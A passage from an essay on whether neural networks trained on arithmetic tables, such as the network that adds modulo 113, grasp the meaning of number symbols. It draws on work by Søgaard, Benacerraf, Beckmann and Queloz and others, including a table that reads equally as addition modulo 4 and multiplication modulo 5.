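Numbers are an awkward example for this argument, though, because nobody has seen or touched one. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on reference in this way, pointing out that many meaningful words don't refer to anything. In their view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "prime number" as an example of a concept that people don't ground directly in perception. We learn what it means by learning how it relates to multiplication and division.

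Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can work out from a model's design, training data or training task whether it has meanings, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The circles are relevant evidence because they show that the network's representations of numbers are related in ways that mirror addition.

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that it could, in a non-trivial sense.

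Søgaard argues that language models must have at least *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text. Most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they need another way to guess missing words, and he thinks this requires semantics. He says one can deny that models have inferential semantics only by claiming that they have memorised all their inferences.

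This overlooks shortcuts. The network that ignored the thousands digit hadn't learned to add four-digit numbers, even though it hadn't memorised its answers. Søgaard could accept this, because he thinks a model's unreliable associations can be semantic too, but then a model can have semantics in his sense and still get the rule wrong. His argument about memory also doesn't apply to the network that adds modulo 113, which had room for all its training sums and memorised them before it learned the rule.

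He proposes a test that doesn't depend on memory. A language model has inferential semantics if and only if it has learned a *world model*, a network of concepts that covers a good part of everyday life and has relations that people can recognise. He requires broad coverage so that a water clock doesn't count as understanding time. The same requirement excludes the network that adds modulo 113, one of the best-understood examples of learned structure, because it covers only 113 symbols and one operation, even though its relations are recognisable. A language model might pass the test even if it makes more mistakes in addition than that network.

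Conceptual role may also require more than relations among symbols. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) observes that even *inferentialism*, which explains meaning by the inferences that words allow, requires some interaction with the world. Perception has to lead to words, and words to action. For "three", this would include saying "three" on seeing three apples and fetching three apples when asked. A network trained on an addition table does neither. Nor does the model in which Jin and Rinard looked for the meaning of programs, since its robot and grid existed only as text.

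### One table, two operations

Even if relations among symbols are enough for meaning, a single table may contain too few of them. Here is a complete table for four letters:

| ∘ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | B | C | D |
| **B** | B | C | D | A |
| **C** | C | D | A | B |
| **D** | D | A | B | C |

There are at least two ways to read it:

| Reading | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
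| Addition modulo 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiplication modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The entry C ∘ D = B, for example, can mean 2 + 3 = 1 modulo 4 or 4 × 3 = 2 modulo 5. All 16 entries are correct under both readings. This works because 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ modulo 5, and we multiply powers of 2 by adding their exponents. The next power, 2⁴, is 16, which is 1 modulo 5, so the exponents add modulo 4. Every prime p has at least one number, called a *primitive root*, whose powers run through all the non-zero numbers modulo p, so the relabelling that Power and colleagues pointed out works for every prime.

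Suppose one researcher writes out the sums modulo 4, another writes out the products modulo 5, and both replace the numbers with letters as above. They now have the same data. If they train identical networks on it in the same way, from the same starting weights, they get the same trained network. So nothing inside the network can make C mean 2 for one researcher and 4 for the other.

Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. Subtraction and division are related in the same way as addition and multiplication, and Power and colleagues found that networks needed about the same amount of data to learn x − y as x/y. Nguyen's network multiplied by arranging numbers in order of their exponents and adding.

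The ambiguity remains even if we know that the operation is addition. In the table above, B and D can swap places without making any entry wrong, so we can't tell which of them is 1 and which is 3. Modulo 113, multiplying every number by the same factor from 1 to 112 turns each correct sum into another correct sum. With a factor of 8, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 8 + 16 = 24. So we can identify 0 from the addition table, because adding it leaves other numbers unchanged, but we can't tell which of the other 112 labels stands for 1.

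Only a circle with frequency 1 would have 0, 1, 2 and 3 in counting order, and none of the five circles in the weights of Nanda and colleagues' network has that frequency. At frequency 14, for example, the numbers next to 0 are 8 and 105. The network can add correctly without representing 1 as the number that comes after 0.

### Is a place in a structure enough?

Paul Benacerraf's *What Numbers Could Not Be* (1965) suggests that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. In one construction, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 17. In another, each number after 0 is a set containing only the number before it, so 3 is not a member of 17. Both give correct arithmetic, and no fact of arithmetic determines which is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not particular objects. On his view,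 to be 3 is just to have a certain place in a sequence, after 2 and before 4, and any objects arranged in the right way can serve as the numbers.

On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether C really stands for 2 or 4 when we have only the table, because both readings describe the same structure. A network that has learned this structure has learned everything that can be learned from the table. The relabelling argument therefore shows that the table doesn't determine what the symbols refer to, but it doesn't rule out that the network has learned their meaning in the structural sense.

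But ordinary number words don't have that meaning. The whole numbers form an endless line, and ordinary addition gives each a distinct place on it. Adding 0 changes nothing, 1 is the only other number that isn't the sum of two smaller ones, 2 is 1 + 1, and so on. Under addition modulo 113, the numbers form a circle on which all the places except 0 are interchangeable. A follower of Benacerraf should therefore say that the network's "4" stands for a place on this circle, which is neither the number four nor a day in a 113-day week.

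A richer table gives the symbols more distinctive roles. Power and colleagues also trained networks on a mixed operation modulo 97, which divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even. The networks generalised on this table too. No two labels in it are interchangeable, because any relabelling that keeps the subtractions correct has to multiply every number by the same factor, and only a factor of 1 also keeps the divisions correct.

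But even a symbol with a unique role could belong to more than one system. Ordinary addition has the same structure as multiplication of powers of 2, with 3 + 4 = 7 becoming 8 × 16 = 128. An octopus that intercepted only sums in an unfamiliar notation couldn't tell which of the two operations it was seeing.

Language models have much more evidence, because their training text also includes statements that cars have 4 wheels and that a week has 7 days. Bender and Koller could object that "wheels" is only another symbol. Søgaard replies that the relations among words can help connect them with something outside the text. Researchers have produced bilingual dictionaries by matching how models arrange the words of two languages, without learning from any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only syntax or inferential semantics. He calls the result *weak*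 referential semantics, because it connects words with another representation rather than with the world itself.

The dictionaries show that the arrangements match, though researchers did the matching. Whether we can use such a match to work out what each symbol stands for depends on how symmetrical the arrangement is. Words are probably arranged irregularly enough that one language fits another in roughly one way. The circle of numbers modulo 113 fits onto itself in 112 ways that preserve addition, so we couldn't work out which number is which by matching it to another such circle.

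Other philosophers think reference comes from a community. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. We can refer to him without having met him because we belong to a community that has passed on his name. Language models learn from that community's writing, so they may inherit its references. On a broad version of this view, C could mean different things in the two researchers' networks, even though their weights are identical, because one researcher used C for 2 and the other for 4.

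Søgaard objects to a similar consequence of the view that only chatbots refer to things. If the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot changed nothing, two identical models would differ in whether their words refer. He finds this absurd, but it seems less absurd that identical symbols can refer to different things, since "gift" means a present in English and poison in German.

The more serious difficulty is that, if reference comes entirely from the community, learning the rule contributes nothing to reference. A lookup table written by the researcher who built the network would refer to the same numbers. Someone who takes this view can say that a network's symbols mean numbers, but can't use its success on unseen sums as evidence.

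### Understanding as seeing connections

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask whether models understand, and they define understanding as a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
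| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | A transformer's record of the board in the game Othello |
| Principled | Many separate facts and the rule behind them | The network that adds modulo 113 |

The bridge feature responds to descriptions in different languages and to pictures. When researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature affects the model's output. In the Othello model, simple probes could read the state of every square once researchers labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. Towards the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a warning that models may switch to shortcuts when these are good enough.

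They see grokking as a move from rote memory to principled understanding. They argue that the circuit for addition meets the main conditions in philosophical accounts of explanatory understanding because it brings many facts under one principle, relies on mathematical truths, and extends to new cases.

They don't count every general-purpose circuit. An *induction head*, for example, continues a repeated pattern by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. It works for any tokens, but it doesn't connect facts under a principle.

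By Beckmann and Queloz's definition, the network that adds modulo 113 understands something, and relabelling its symbols doesn't change that. But the conditions are easy to meet, since a pocket calculator also brings many sums under one procedure based on mathematical truths, and it works for sums nobody has ever entered. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure during training, whereas engineers built the calculator's. Whether a system understands would then depend partly on how it acquired its procedure.

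They also describe this understanding as *crystallised*, because it stays fixed once training ends. *Fluid* understanding would mean working out a new principle when a new problem requires it. The models that He and colleagues trained on rules of the form ax + by had a limited form of fluid understanding, since they could apply rules they had never trained on after seeing a few examples.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss what could make a network's use of a concept wrong, which bears on Kripke's sceptic. Some philosophers say that a state can have the function of representing something because selection favoured it for doing so, and training is a kind of selection. If so, activating the state for something else is an error. But it is unclear whether, by this standard, Doshi and colleagues' networks made errors when they gave true answers to sums for which training had rewarded false ones.

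Beckmann and Queloz's main caveat is that large language models use many mechanisms in parallel, from recall of training text to general circuits, and seem to have little central control over them. A model may therefore contain a good circuit but use a worse one. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to its content could overwhelm it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if the argument's conclusion was that some apples are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a few general principles or many shallow tricks.

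They also cite evidence that these mechanisms are partly separable. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a model that each mattered for only a few inputs. The model then recited less text from memory but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways for addition, which shows that using several mechanisms at once isn't a defect in itself. Doing so undermines the claim that a model has learned a rule only if it makes the model's answers wrong or inconsistent somewhere in the range.

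By contrast, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the claim that nobody understands how neural networks work. They argue that experts designed and built the networks, and know what the networks are for and what function they are supposed to approximate. In their view, "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates, and people use it to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. They also compare networks to databases, which hold data without understanding the world.

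The network that adds modulo 113 is a difficult case for this position. Nanda and colleagues already knew its design, training data and intended function, but they had to analyse the trained weights to discover that it added by rotation. The held-out sums are also a problem for the comparison with databases. Even if we describe the network as storing its data in compressed form, that form has captured the rule if it also gives the right answers to sums that were left out.

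Guest and colleagues are right that "understanding" has no agreed technical meaning. Beckmann and Queloz reach their conclusion partly because they define understanding as grasping connections. Searle could accept everything they say about the circuit and still deny that the network understands addition, because the circuit gives the network no way to know that its symbols stand for numbers.
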